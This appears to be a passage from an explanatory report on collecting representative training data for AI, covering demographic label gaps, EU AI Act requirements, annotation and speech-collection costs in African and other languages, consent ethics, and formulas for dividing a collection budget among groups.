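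The most direct remedy is to recruit from the target population, for instance by sampling households from a census, and to include people who have never used the product. A developer can also contact former users who have agreed to it, and track how many users in each group stay. Weighting current users to match the census is cheaper. In the example above, each remaining B speaker would count about five times as much as each A speaker. But the B speakers who stayed may be those whose accents the recogniser already handled well, and weighting would not add data from those who left.

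### Unknown groups and very small ones

All of this assumes the developer knows who belongs to which group. Tomar notes that most institutions that audit their models lack complete demographic data. Some institutions never collected it, some people decline to give it, and some records are inconsistent. The gaps can also be larger for some groups than for others.

Tomar tested how much missing labels matter by hiding them while a model was being adjusted for fairness. This changed which method the audit recommended in 37% of cases. Rerunning the audit with complete labels, a different random seed and partly different data changed the recommendation in 54% of cases, so hiding labels had less effect than ordinary noise. This finding applies only to the adjustment stage. Tomar kept every label for measuring the results, and nobody could have compared the groups without them.

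Even when the labels are complete, the groups may be too small. Suppose the developer recruits 10,000 people and wants to look at combinations of two languages, two sexes, six age bands and ten regions. That makes 240 combinations, averaging 42 people each. B speakers make up 10% of the sample, so their 120 combinations average only eight. If 3% of people were over 65, the sample would probably contain one or two B-speaking women over 65 from each region.

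Tomar ignored groups with fewer than 25 people in the test data. Even for a group of 25, the margin of error on a model's accuracy is roughly 20 percentage points either way if the model is right for about half the group.

Developers often respond by balancing one trait at a time. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe researchers who had to do this when balancing the people shown in ImageNet, a large image dataset, because there were too few pictures for combinations such as race and gender. Balancing this way can hide problems. In Tomar's tests, when a method narrowed a gap by race or by sex, results for combinations of the two got worse in 70% of cases. But the same thing happened in 55% of comparisons between two runs of the unadjusted model, so much of that 70% was noise.

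The noise also makes it hard to decide whom to recruit next. Two runs of the unadjusted model disagreed 58% of the time about which combination of race and sex was worst off. A developer who spent the budget on whichever small group came last in a single test would often choose the wrong group.

These difficulties are greatest for general-purpose chatbots. In August, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that ChatGPT had more than a billion users (*OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像*, 2026). They share no single purpose that would define an intended population, and a representative sample of the world's adults would be mostly people who don't use the product. Sampling by need instead of by person doesn't make the task much smaller. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) divides work use into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries, which makes about 16,000 combinations. If the work messages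 in a monthly sample of a million were spread evenly over these combinations, each would get about 20.

A developer can't pay for enough examples to fill all those cells. It can set minimums for a shorter list, such as the main languages and the uses where a mistake would do the most harm, and rely on crawled data for the rest. The sample then no longer represents all users in proportion, so the developer has to decide openly which groups to leave out.

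### What the law requires

For some products, the law limits the choice of whom the data should represent. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The data used to train, validate and test these systems must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. It must also have suitable statistical properties for the people "in relation to whom" the system is meant to be used. For a hiring tool, those people include the applicants, although the users are recruiters. The data must also take account of the place and setting where the system will operate.

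The article doesn't say whether "representative" means a miniature of the population, coverage of its groups, or something else. The word "sufficiently" leaves room for a developer to collect extra data from a small group. Because the article refers to the system's purpose, the same sample can be lawful for one product and inadequate for another.

Checking for bias may require sensitive data, such as data on race or health, whose use European privacy law normally restricts. The EU AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They can't share the sensitive data with other organisations, and they must restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

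The duties in Article 10 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component of regulated products such as lifts. As of December 2026, developers are preparing for Article 10 but don't yet have to comply with it.

Developers of general-purpose models already have a different duty, which is to publish a summary of the content they trained on. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the duty began in August 2025 for new models, and enforcement was to start a year later. Developers of older models have until August 2027. The official template asks where the data came from, including whether the developer crawled it or took it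 from users. Its main purpose is to help people enforce rights such as copyright, and it doesn't require the data to match the model's users. By 12 January 2026, the researchers had found only five published summaries.

Health regulators have been more specific about whom the data should represent. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration and its counterparts in Canada and Britain published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under one of them, clinical studies, training data and test data should include enough patients with the relevant characteristics of the intended patient population, such as age, sex, race and ethnicity, for the results to apply to it. The principle also covers how the device will be used and the measurements fed into it, so a skin-cancer detector trained on the right patients could still fall short if all its training pictures came from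 specialist cameras and clinics used phones. The principles aren't binding and don't set a minimum number of patients for any group.

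## What targeted collection costs

Once a developer knows whom its data should represent, it has to find those people, persuade them to take part and pay them. Their pay is often a small part of the unit cost. The developer also pays recruiters, translators, checkers and managers, and it pays for some recordings or labels that turn out to be unusable.

### What annotators earn

Annotators have no standard pay rate, even within one country. Pay was at the top end for Community Alignment, a preference dataset that Meta collected in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset's hourly rates depended on annotators' country and education. For *CARE* (2025), Guo, Naous and colleagues hired native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese to judge how well chatbots answered questions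 about the speakers' cultures. Most annotators for *SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests how well models understand South-East Asian cultures, were students at local universities.

*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) used a crowdsourcing platform to hire five people in each of 12 countries to judge whether chatbots showed faults such as political bias. *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) recruited three people each in India, Kenya and Nigeria to label how YouTube comments treat gender, and paid them by the day.

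| Work | Pay | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing chatbot answers, five countries | $28–90 an hour | 2026 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Rating answers about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture | $18 an hour | 2025 | Guo and colleagues |
| Labelling in South-East Asian languages | $17 an hour | 2026 | *SEA-NLI* |
| Judging chatbot behaviour, US | $13 an hour | 2026 | Ayad and colleagues |
| The same, Nigeria | $7 an hour | 2026 | Ayad and colleagues |
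| The same, India | $5 an hour | 2026 | Ayad and colleagues |
| Labelling YouTube comments, Kenya | $10.47–13.92 a day | 2026 | Koch and colleagues |
| The same, Nigeria | $8.60 a day | 2026 | Koch and colleagues |
| The same, India | $4.40 a day | 2026 | Koch and colleagues |

Over an eight-hour day, $4.40 is 55 cents an hour, about a ninth of the crowdsourcing platform's rate for India. A developer who budgets with the wrong figure could therefore misjudge the cost of each Indian annotator by a factor of about nine.

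The cost of a label also depends on how long it takes and how much preparation it needs. The main round of annotation by Ayad and colleagues cost $3,022.50 for 1,860 judgements, which works out at ten minutes' pay for each. One judgement cost 83 cents in India and $2.50 in Germany. Two earlier pilot rounds cost another $2,362.50, which raises the average cost per judgement from $1.63 to $2.90.

Cheaper annotators were at least as consistent as expensive ones. Nigerian annotators, at $7 an hour, agreed with one another far more often than French annotators did at $13. The French annotators may have had more varied opinions, in which case a developer would need more of them to capture that range.

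Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. If each comparison took three minutes, pay alone would total about $330,000 to $1.05 million. Meta also recruited 15,000 people in the five countries, but they answered a separate survey.

### What goes into an hour of speech

Collecting speech takes more steps than labelling text. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) gives the pay rates for most of the jobs in a project that recorded 3,005 hours of speech in five Kenyan languages.

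The first cost is finding people. The project relied on local mobilisers, often respected figures in their communities, to invite people who fitted its quotas. For languages such as Maasai and Somali, it also paid recruitment coordinators 700 Kenyan shillings (about $5.40) for each speaker who completed an hour of usable speech. The speakers earned about $16 per usable hour.

This approach reached speakers of the right languages, but too few of them were older. The quotas called for at least 15% of contributors from each of five age bands, so at least 30% should have been 50 or older. Only 5.2% were known to be over 40. Ages were missing for 39.5% of contributors, but among the rest, under 9% were over 40. A developer who insisted on meeting the quotas would probably have to pay much more to find each additional older speaker.

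Some speakers read sentences aloud, and each sentence costs 8 cents to write or translate. An hour of usable read speech takes 800 to 1,000 sentences. If every sentence is new and only one person reads it, the text for one hour costs $62 to $77, four or five times what the speaker earns. The team reused existing texts where it could. It also collected about three-quarters of its hours as spontaneous speech, with speakers answering a question or describing a picture.

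The project saved the cost of a studio by having speakers record on smartphones, but it had to build an app because existing platforms were too hard to adapt. The app didn't work reliably on older budget phones, so this approach excluded some of the people who could least afford a better one.

Staff briefed the speakers on the project and asked for their consent. Reviewers later listened to the recordings and rejected 1.5–5% of read clips and 6–17% of spontaneous ones, depending on the language. Background noise accounted for 30.5% of rejections.

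Strict checking can make a dataset less representative. *Voice Isn’t Failing LMICs* (2026), an ICTworks guest article from the language-access nonprofit CLEAR Global, argues that speech datasets should include background noise because people don't speak in laboratory conditions. Rejecting every clip with traffic noise makes transcription easier, but a recogniser trained on the remaining clips may work less well in the street.

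Spontaneous speech also has to be transcribed, which can be expensive even where wages are low. Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025), in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, timed ten people correcting machine-made transcripts of Bambara. Each hour of audio took about 36 hours of work at home, where power cuts and poor internet connections are common. It took about 30 hours when three of the transcribers were observed in an office for a day. Professionals typically take three to six hours to transcribe an hour of English.

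All nine Bambara transcribers who answered a survey had degrees, but six had studied written Bambara for less than three years, because Malian schools teach in French. The transcribers had to work out how to spell sounds they rarely see written down.

American firms charge $90 to $180 to transcribe an hour of English audio, or about $30 per hour of work. If an hour of Bambara audio takes 30 hours to transcribe, a transcriber paid $1.50 an hour would cost $45, half the lowest English price. At $7 an hour, the rate Ayad and colleagues give for Nigeria and Uganda, the same transcript would cost $210, more than the highest English price.

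Estimates for the whole process are higher than the rates for any one job. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025) puts the cost of collecting human speech in languages without existing speech technology at more than $100 to $150 an hour, even in the best case. It also cites the makers of NaijaVoices, a dataset in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, who put its "true cost" at more than $600,000.

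| What the money buys | Cost | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's pay, Kenya | $16 per usable hour | 2026 | Wanzare and colleagues |
| Transcription, Kenya | $38 an hour | 2026 | Wanzare and colleagues |
| Checking transcripts, Kenya | $27 an hour | 2026 | Wanzare and colleagues |
| Transcription of English, US | $90–180 per hour of audio | 2025 | Diarra and colleagues |
| Whole process, African languages, best case | more than $100–150 per hour | 2025 | *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* |
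| Whole process, Hausa in NaijaVoices | about $345 per hour, if the three languages cost the same | 2025 | *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* |

The same work found that computer-generated speech costs less than 1% as much as human speech, excluding fixed costs. But Diarra and colleagues warn that generated speech is much less valuable for training a recogniser, because it lacks the variety of real speech.

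### Why small groups cost more per example

Some costs rise with every hour of speech, and others are the same whether the developer collects ten hours or ten thousand. If F is the fixed cost of including a group, v is the cost of each further hour and n is the number of hours, then:

unit cost = v + F / n

In the two-language country from earlier, with invented prices, an hour of A costs $150 and an hour of B costs $100 before fixed costs, because speakers of A earn more. Each language also has a fixed cost of $50,000. If the developer collects 5,000 hours of A and 100 hours of B, the total cost per hour is $160 for A and $600 for B. Lower wages save $50 an hour in B, but the fixed cost adds $500 an hour because it is spread over only 100 hours.

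CLEAR Global's *Designing your project* illustrates some of these fixed costs. It describes a 13-month pilot in Hausa, Kanuri and Shuwa Arabic, spoken in north-east Nigeria, which aimed to collect 50 to 100 hours of speech in each language to train speech recognisers. The team found only about 1,500 usable sentences in Shuwa Arabic. At the Kenyan project's rate, those would yield less than two hours of usable speech, or about five if three people read each sentence. Linguists had to write or adapt more sentences for all three languages.

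Volunteer projects also have fixed requirements, though these take time rather than money. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice localisation overhaul*, Mozilla's Common Voice used to require volunteers to translate at least 60% of the website's interface, or 824 pieces of text, before anyone could record in their language. They also had to collect 750 sentences for a language with few resources or 5,000 for one with many, but the translation requirement was the same for all languages.

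Staff are another fixed cost. The roles in CLEAR Global's *Building your team* include a language-technology specialist, a technical lead, a data protection specialist and a project coordinator. Suppose those four people together cost $100,000 a year. A 13-month pilot that collected 100 hours in each of three languages would then spend about $360 on their salaries alone for each hour collected.

A project can share some of these costs between groups. The Kenyan team used one app for five languages, so adding a sixth would be cheaper than starting again. But the team would still need prompts, recruiters and transcribers for the new language, and none of its current recruiters and transcribers might speak it.

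### A budget for 500 hours

The Kenyan rates are detailed enough to price a collection of 500 hours of spontaneous speech in one language, about the size of the project's Maasai (505 hours) and Somali (502 hours) collections. The budget below assumes that 500 speakers each record one usable hour, that clips last 55 seconds, and that reviewers reject one clip in ten. It also assumes that two staff members spend 20 days in the field and meet 25 speakers a day. All conversions use a rate of 130 shillings (Ksh) to the dollar.

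| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers' pay | 500 hours at Ksh 2,000 | $7,700 |
| Recruitment | 500 speakers at Ksh 700 | $2,700 |
| Refreshments | 500 speakers at Ksh 200 | $800 |
| Field visits | 20 days at Ksh 20,000 for venue, beds, meals and airtime | $3,100 |
| Prompts | 4,727 text prompts at Ksh 10 and 5,469 image prompts at Ksh 15 | $1,000 |
| Checking recordings | about 36,000 clips at Ksh 3 | $800 |
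| Transcription | 500 hours at Ksh 5,000 | $19,200 |
| Checking transcripts | 500 hours at Ksh 3,500 | $13,500 |
| **Total** | | **$48,800** |

That is about $98 an hour. The speakers receive 16% of the money, while transcribing and checking the transcripts take 67%.

The biggest uncertainty is whether Wanzare and colleagues use "an hour of transcription" to mean an hour of audio, as the budget assumes, or an hour of work. If they mean an hour of work, and the language takes as long to transcribe as Bambara, transcription would cost $577,000 instead of $19,200. An hour of audio is much more plausible, because $38 for an hour's work would be about three times what Koch and colleagues paid their Kenyan annotators for a whole day.

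But if the rate is per hour of audio, a transcriber who needed 30 hours to transcribe it would earn only about $1.30 an hour. Some Kenyan languages are probably quicker to transcribe than Bambara. Kikuyu, for example, has a stronger written tradition. If each hour of audio did take 30 hours to transcribe and the developer paid $7 per hour of work, the total budget would be about $135,000.

The budget also leaves out salaries, transport, the app and ethics approval. At the NaijaVoices figure of $345 an hour, 500 hours would cost about $173,000. A developer who budgeted only for the direct payments would probably run out of money, though the gap isn't a precise measure of overheads because the two projects worked differently.

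A project can look much cheaper if it transcribes only part of its audio. Local experts transcribed about 10–17% of the recordings in *WAXAL* (2026), a collection of spontaneous speech from 5,021 people in African languages. If the Kenyan-style project transcribed 15% of its audio, its total cost would fall to about $21,000, or $42 per recorded hour, but a developer who needs transcripts would pay $280 per transcribed hour.

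Recordings also shrink during processing. Diarra and colleagues report that the Bambara team kept about 70% of its audio, or 423 hours, after software cut out long silences and inaudible speech. An hour of usable speech therefore costs more than a recorded hour, and project descriptions don't always make clear which price they give.

### How this compares with crawled audio

Five hundred hours of uncompressed audio, at a quality commonly used for speech recognition, take up about 58 gigabytes. Storing them in the cloud costs a little over a dollar a month at a plausible price of two cents per gigabyte a month. The developer also pays for downloading and filtering, but those costs are tiny compared with $48,800.

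But crawled audio rarely comes with a reliable transcript. If the developer found 500 hours of B online and paid people to transcribe and check them at the Kenyan rates, it would cost about $33,000. Crawling would save only about a third of the budget, and the developer would know less about who was speaking.

The saving is far greater in pretraining, which doesn't need transcripts. Without transcription, a budget like the Kenyan one is about $32 an hour. At that rate, commissioning the 4.3 million hours that Meta used would cost nearly $140 million, and there might not be enough speakers available to record them. For fine-tuning a recogniser in a small language, targeted collection is much closer in price to the alternative.

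### Who pays

A company will usually pay for data if it expects the people who benefit to bring in more revenue than the data costs. Suppose 500 hours of B cost $173,000 and each new user brings in $2. The company then needs 86,500 new users to break even. It might find that many in a language with 5 million speakers, but not in one with 50,000.

Each company would rather someone else paid for openly shared data, since its competitors can use them for free. Governments and charities don't need to earn the money back, and they fund much of the work in smaller languages. The Gates Foundation paid for the whole Kenyan project. Singapore's National Research Foundation supported *SEA-NLI* through its programme for national language models.

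In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a much larger effort in *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*. Its partners aim for an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. They plan to build shared open datasets, benchmarks and working tools. The partners include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, along with groups that already collect data, such as Karya in India and Digital Umuganda in Rwanda.

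So far this is a pledge. The statement doesn't include the amount each partner will contribute or the number of hours of speech they will collect. The foundation had committed $1 billion to AI a week earlier, but the Associated Press reports that this money is for improving health, education and small farmers' practices, so it isn't a budget for language data. The Kenyan recordings already exist, and anyone can request access to them, but they come from a project that began before the coalition.

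Project Vaani shows how long targeted collection can take. The Indian Institute of Science runs the project with funding from Google, and aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech from about a million people across all of India's districts. By the end of 2024, the first phase had delivered about 14,000 hours from 80 districts, which was less than a tenth of the target but several times the size of the Kenyan collection. The project has released more since.

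Diarra and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 3,000 languages have an established writing system. Collecting 500 hours in each would cost about $150 million at $98 an hour, or $520 million at $345. The actual cost would probably be higher, because the smallest languages have few people who can transcribe them, and some may not have 500 willing speakers.

### What it costs the people sampled

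The developer's budget leaves out what the speakers give up. The Kenyan project paid speakers only for usable hours. If reviewers reject one clip in ten, speakers have to record about 556 hours to be paid for 500. Many speakers also disliked giving the project their phone and identity numbers, which it needed to pay them. Some had expected cash as soon as they finished recording.

A person who agrees to be recorded may not know what the recording will be used for. Removing names doesn't make a voice anonymous, and ICTworks stresses informed consent in conflict zones, where a recording could identify the speaker. Better recognition of a group's speech or faces can also help a government or employer monitor that group. Wanzare and colleagues forbid using their data for surveillance, but their licence lets anyone copy and reuse it with credit, so the ban would be difficult to enforce once copies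 had spread.

In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors working for Google had offered homeless people in Atlanta $5 gift cards for scans of their faces. Google wanted face unlocking on its phones to work better for people with darker skin. Former workers said that managers had told them to hurry people through the consent form and to describe the scan as a game. The gap in Google's data was real, but fixing it didn't justify misleading the people being scanned. Google suspended the collection after the report.

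Proper consent takes more work, and a project has to fund some of it after collection ends. FHIBE, a set of 10,318 images that Sony published in 2025, shows 1,981 people who agreed to take part and were paid. They can withdraw at any time, so Sony has to be able to find and remove their pictures for as long as it distributes the set.

Defenders of targeted collection can reply that developers usually crawl people's data without asking them. The tailor in the two-language country may never learn that a model has trained on her shop's website, and nobody pays her. A guest on someone else's podcast has even less say, because only the site's owner can request that it not be crawled. By that standard, a Kenyan speaker who hears an explanation, signs a form and receives $16 has been treated better than most people whose words are in a training set.

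The reply is right about crawling, but it doesn't excuse failing to get proper consent in targeted collection. A collector who seeks out particular people can ask them properly, whereas someone crawling the web would have to contact millions of authors. The people sought out are also often poor, and may find a small payment hard to refuse.

Paying people fairly doesn't give them control over how their data is used. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, kept that control by collecting the data itself. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud, producing some 300 hours of speech in te reo Māori, the Māori language, in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recogniser. It shares data under a licence rather than releasing the recordings openly. Users need its permission, and it expects their use of the data to benefit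 Māori.

This approach needs an institution that people already trust, and many language communities don't have one with the necessary technical staff. It also means that outside developers can't freely use the data, so their products may continue to work badly in the language. The Gates Foundation statement calls for data that are open to every builder and also for "data sovereignty", meaning that communities decide how others use their data. The coalition can't meet both goals if a community keeps its recordings to itself.

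## How to divide a collection budget among groups

Once a developer knows what an hour of speech costs in each language, it still has to decide how many hours of each to buy. Statisticians have worked on a similar problem since 1934, when Jerzy Neyman showed how to divide a fixed number of interviews among the parts of a population. His rule is a good starting point, but a model's errors behave differently from a survey's, so small groups should get a larger share of the budget than his rule gives them.

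### The rule from survey sampling

Suppose a pollster samples each group separately, then combines the group averages according to their shares of the population. The variance of the result, which measures how far it typically lands from the truth, is

variance = Σ W² S² / n

For each group, W is its share of the population, S is the standard deviation of answers within it, and n is the number of people in its sample. (The formula assumes that the sample takes in only a small part of each group.) If an interview costs c, spending one more dollar on the group reduces the variance by about W²S² / (cn²). If that figure were higher for one group than for another, the pollster could do better by moving a dollar between them. The best division makes it equal for every group, which gives

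n ∝ W S / √c

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, a standard textbook, proves this rule, and survey software such as SAS has it built in. Wright (2016), in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*, points out that Neyman's own formula implicitly assumes equal costs, so it has no square root. If the groups are also equally varied, S drops out too and only W is left, which means proportional sampling. Proportional sampling is therefore the best choice for a survey whose groups differ only in size.

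Cochran gives an example where they differ in more than that. He uses a sample of 24 cities to estimate the total 1930 population of 64 large American cities, which was 19.6 million. The 16 largest cities varied much more in size than the other 48. A proportional sample, with 6 of the largest cities and 18 of the rest, gives a standard error of 1.37 million people. Taking 12 from each group reduces it to 1.04 million, and Neyman's rule gives almost exactly that split.

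Because the allocation depends on the square root of cost, a higher cost per interview reduces a group's share of the interviews less than one might expect. In the two-language country, where 90% of people speak A and 10% speak B, suppose an interview in B costs ten times as much as one in A and the spreads are equal. B then gets 3.4% of the interviews instead of 10%, but uses 26% of the budget.

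The rule also applies to test sets. For an outcome that is either right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(e(1 − e)), where e is the error rate. The recogniser that gets 5% of words wrong in A and 50% wrong in B therefore has a standard deviation of 0.22 in A and 0.5 in B. If recordings cost the same in both languages, putting about 20% of the test set in B, twice its share of the population, gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate. For a precise estimate for B alone, Cochran advises treating B as a population in its own right, with a sample large enough to estimate its error rate without data from A.

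### Why a small group needs more than its share

Training data need a different rule, because the aim is to reduce each group's errors instead of estimating one number. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error that a group experiences as

error = σ² m^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

Here m is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number in the whole dataset. The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own data can reduce, such as a recogniser's errors on B's vocabulary. The second is the part that data from any group can reduce, such as errors in separating speech from noise. The last, δ, is the error that would remain with any amount of data. The values of σ, τ and δ can differ between groups. The exponents p and q describe how quickly the error falls as data are added. If p is 1, doubling a group's data halves the first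 term. If p is 0.5, halving that term takes four times as much data.

Suppose the developer can afford a fixed number of examples and wants the lowest average error across the population. The second and third terms don't depend on how it divides them, so only the first matters. One more example from a group reduces the population's average error in proportion to γσ² / m^(p+1), where γ is the group's share of the population. Making this equal for every group gives the best allocation:

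group's share of the data ∝ (γσ²)^(1/(p+1))

With p = 1 and equal σ, each group's share of the data is proportional to the square root of its share of the population. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1, so B gets 25% of the data despite having 10% of the people.

For example, suppose the developer can afford 1,000 hours and σ² is 1,000 in both languages. A language with 100 hours then has 10 percentage points of error that more data in that language could remove, and a language with 200 hours has 5 points.

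| Hours of A | Hours of B | Removable error in A | Removable error in B | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 1.1 points | 20.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 900 | 100 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 750 | 250 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Moving from proportional sampling to the best split raises the error for each speaker of A by about 0.2 points and lowers it for each speaker of B by 6 points. A has nine times as many speakers, but the total reduction for B is still larger than the total increase for A. At the proportional split, an extra hour of B reduces the average error nine times as much as an extra hour of A, because the recogniser has been trained on much less of B.

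The table also shows that proportional and equal sampling give the same average, which always happens when p is 1 and σ is equal across groups. Any split between them does better, and any share for B from 20% to 30% gives an average within 2% of the best. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, an article published by Statistics Canada, proves a similar result for surveys, that there is a flat region around the best compromise between proportional sampling and Neyman's rule.

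With equal spreads and costs, the survey rule would have given B only 10%. The rules differ because a pollster combines the groups into one estimate. Errors in the separate group averages are independent and partly cancel, so a group with a tenth of the population has a weight of only a hundredth in the variance of that estimate. A recogniser's errors don't cancel this way, because a speaker of B gets no benefit from its accuracy in A. The error in B therefore has a weight of a tenth, the share of the population that experiences it.

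The 25% figure depends on p. B's best share falls to 19% when p is 0.5, and approaches 10% as p approaches zero. In Rolf and colleagues' fits to five real datasets, p ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54, so 25% is probably too high for many tasks. When p is small, extra data help every group slowly, so there is less to gain from moving data towards the smaller group.

Differences in σ can raise or lower B's best share. With p back at 1, if B has a complicated grammar that A's data don't help the model learn, so that B's σ² is four times A's, B's best share rises to 40%. For B's best share to be no more than 10%, its σ² would have to be at most a ninth of A's.

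With more than two groups, Rolf and colleagues prove that when σ is equal across groups, any group of average size or smaller should get at least its population share of the data. A group of above-average size can also get more than its share. In their example with p = 1, four groups with 68%, 30%, 1% and 1% of the population should get about 52%, 35%, 6% and 6% of the data.

The answer therefore depends on how the developer draws the groups. Suppose the developer splits the speakers of B into ten dialect groups, each with 1% of the population. The same formula now gives those ten groups 51% of the data in total, although the population is the same. The formula assumes that a recording in one dialect of B helps the other nine no more than a recording in A does. It would probably help them much more, so 51% is too high. It makes sense to divide a group only if its parts need separate data.

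### Adding prices

Rolf and colleagues compare datasets with the same number of examples, so their formula contains no prices. It is easy to extend to a fixed budget if τ is zero, meaning that groups don't help one another. (If τ weren't zero, buying cheap examples from one group would increase n and so reduce every group's error.) The derivation is the same as before, except that the developer compares the benefit of one more dollar instead of one more example. The number of examples from each group is then

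m ∝ (γσ² / c)^(1/(p+1))

where c is the unit cost. If p is 1, σ is equal and an hour of B costs ten times as much as an hour of A, B gets about 9.5% of the hours and 51% of the money. Neyman's rule gave it 26% of the money at the same prices.

The 9.5% is almost the same as B's share of the population because B's high price nearly cancels the reason for oversampling it. At a price ratio of nine, the two effects cancel exactly and proportional sampling is best. A developer who samples in proportion may therefore be close to the best allocation by accident if smaller groups cost more.

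The right price is the cost of one more hour, excluding the fixed cost of including the group. In the earlier example with invented prices, the $50,000 fixed cost made language B look nearly four times as expensive as A, which might have discouraged the developer from buying more of it. But once the developer had paid the fixed costs, an extra hour cost $100 in B and $150 in A. The developer spent $860,000 in total, on 5,000 hours of A and 100 of B. With p = 1 and equal σ, the best use of the same money is about 4,000 hours of A and 1,600 of B, which would cut the removable part of the population's average error by about three-quarters.

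Fixed costs matter when deciding whether to include a group at all. The developer can work out the best allocation with and without the group and compare the results. If the fixed cost would take up most of the budget, leaving the group out may give the better result, but the people in it will then have to rely on whatever the model learns from others.

In *Balancing Quantity and Representativeness in Constrained Geospatial Dataset Design*, Betti and Rolf tested how much prices matter by training models to predict features of American landscapes, including population and tree cover, from satellite images. They sorted the places into eight groups by type of land, assigned each group a price, and used a setting that traded representativeness against the number of examples. When half the groups cost ten times as much as the others, putting the most weight on representativeness worked better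 than buying more data. When two groups cost 50 times as much as the rest, every version of their method led to much better predictions of population and tree cover than ordinary random sampling did. The prices were invented, but the results suggest that a price ratio of ten isn't enough to justify ignoring the expensive groups.

### Estimating the formula from a pilot

To use these formulas, a developer needs σ and p for each group, which nobody knows before collecting data. One way to estimate them is to collect a small pilot sample from each group, train models on different amounts of it, and fit a curve to the results.

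Rolf and colleagues simulated this with book reviews from Goodreads. Their model predicted each review's rating, from one to five, and the two groups were reviews of history books and reviews of fantasy. They fitted the curves to a pilot of 2,500 reviews from each genre, then used them to divide a new training set of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews, aiming to minimise the higher of the two genres' errors rather than the average error. They repeated the experiment ten times with different pilots.

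At every size, the fitted allocation on average gave the worse-off genre a lower error than either proportional or equal sampling did, without raising the average error over both genres. It did slightly worse than the best allocation the researchers found by trying every percentage in turn.

The individual recommendations were much less reassuring. Across ten pilots of the same size, the estimated best share for one genre varied enormously.

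| Size of the new training set | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 reviews | 0.02% | 4% |
| 10,000 reviews | 0.01% | 5% |
| 20,000 reviews | 0.005% | 14% |
| 40,000 reviews | 0.002% | 82% |

A developer planning to collect 40,000 reviews might therefore have ended up with almost none from that genre or with more than 30,000, depending on which 5,000 reviews were in the pilot. Several curves can fit a small pilot about equally well but diverge when the developer extends them to eight times as much data. The goal of minimising the worse group's error probably contributed too, because it can assign almost the whole budget to one group, so a small change in the curves can greatly change the recommended split. Rolf and colleagues advise treating the estimate as one signal among many, especially when the main collection will be much larger than the pilot.

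### Deciding as the data arrive

A developer can avoid predicting so far ahead by collecting data in batches and deciding after each one where to spend next. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) provides a framework for doing this. It requires the cost of an example, a learning curve and a weight for each group. The learning curve relates the model's performance for that group to the amount of data from every group, so it can account for data from one group improving performance for another. The weight reflects how much the developer values a gain in performance for that group. The developer then looks for the allocation within the budget that gives the highest weighted total performance.

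Their example is a model that detects deforestation in satellite images of four countries. The budget is 1,000, and labelling an image costs 2 in country 3 and 1 elsewhere. Performance in a country is the square root of its effective number of images. A local image counts as 1 towards that number, or 0.5 in country 2, and an image from another country counts as 0.3. The numbers of images in the second and third rows of the table follow from these assumptions.

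| Strategy | Images from countries 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| In proportion to land area | 222, 222, 222, 111 | 19.7 | 16.7 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Always sample the worst-served country | 133, 467, 133, 133 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |
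| 50% more weight on country 4 | 143, 0, 0, 857 | 20.0 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 30.0 | 21.2 |

The allocation with the highest average takes no images from two of the countries. Compared with equal sampling, countries 1 and 4 gain 6 points each. Country 2 also gains slightly, from 16.7 to 17.3, because 1,000 images from elsewhere improve the model's performance there more than 200 local images and 600 others did. Country 3, the expensive one, falls from 19.5 to 17.3. A higher average can therefore mean worse service for the people who cost most to reach, who are often the people targeted collection was supposed to help.

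Leaving out two countries makes sense here only because images from one country are worth 30% as much in another. If images were worth nothing outside their own country, the best allocation would include every country, with about 333, 167, 83 and 333 images. For real groups, the amount of transfer has to be measured, and a developer who overestimates it will neglect the groups left out.

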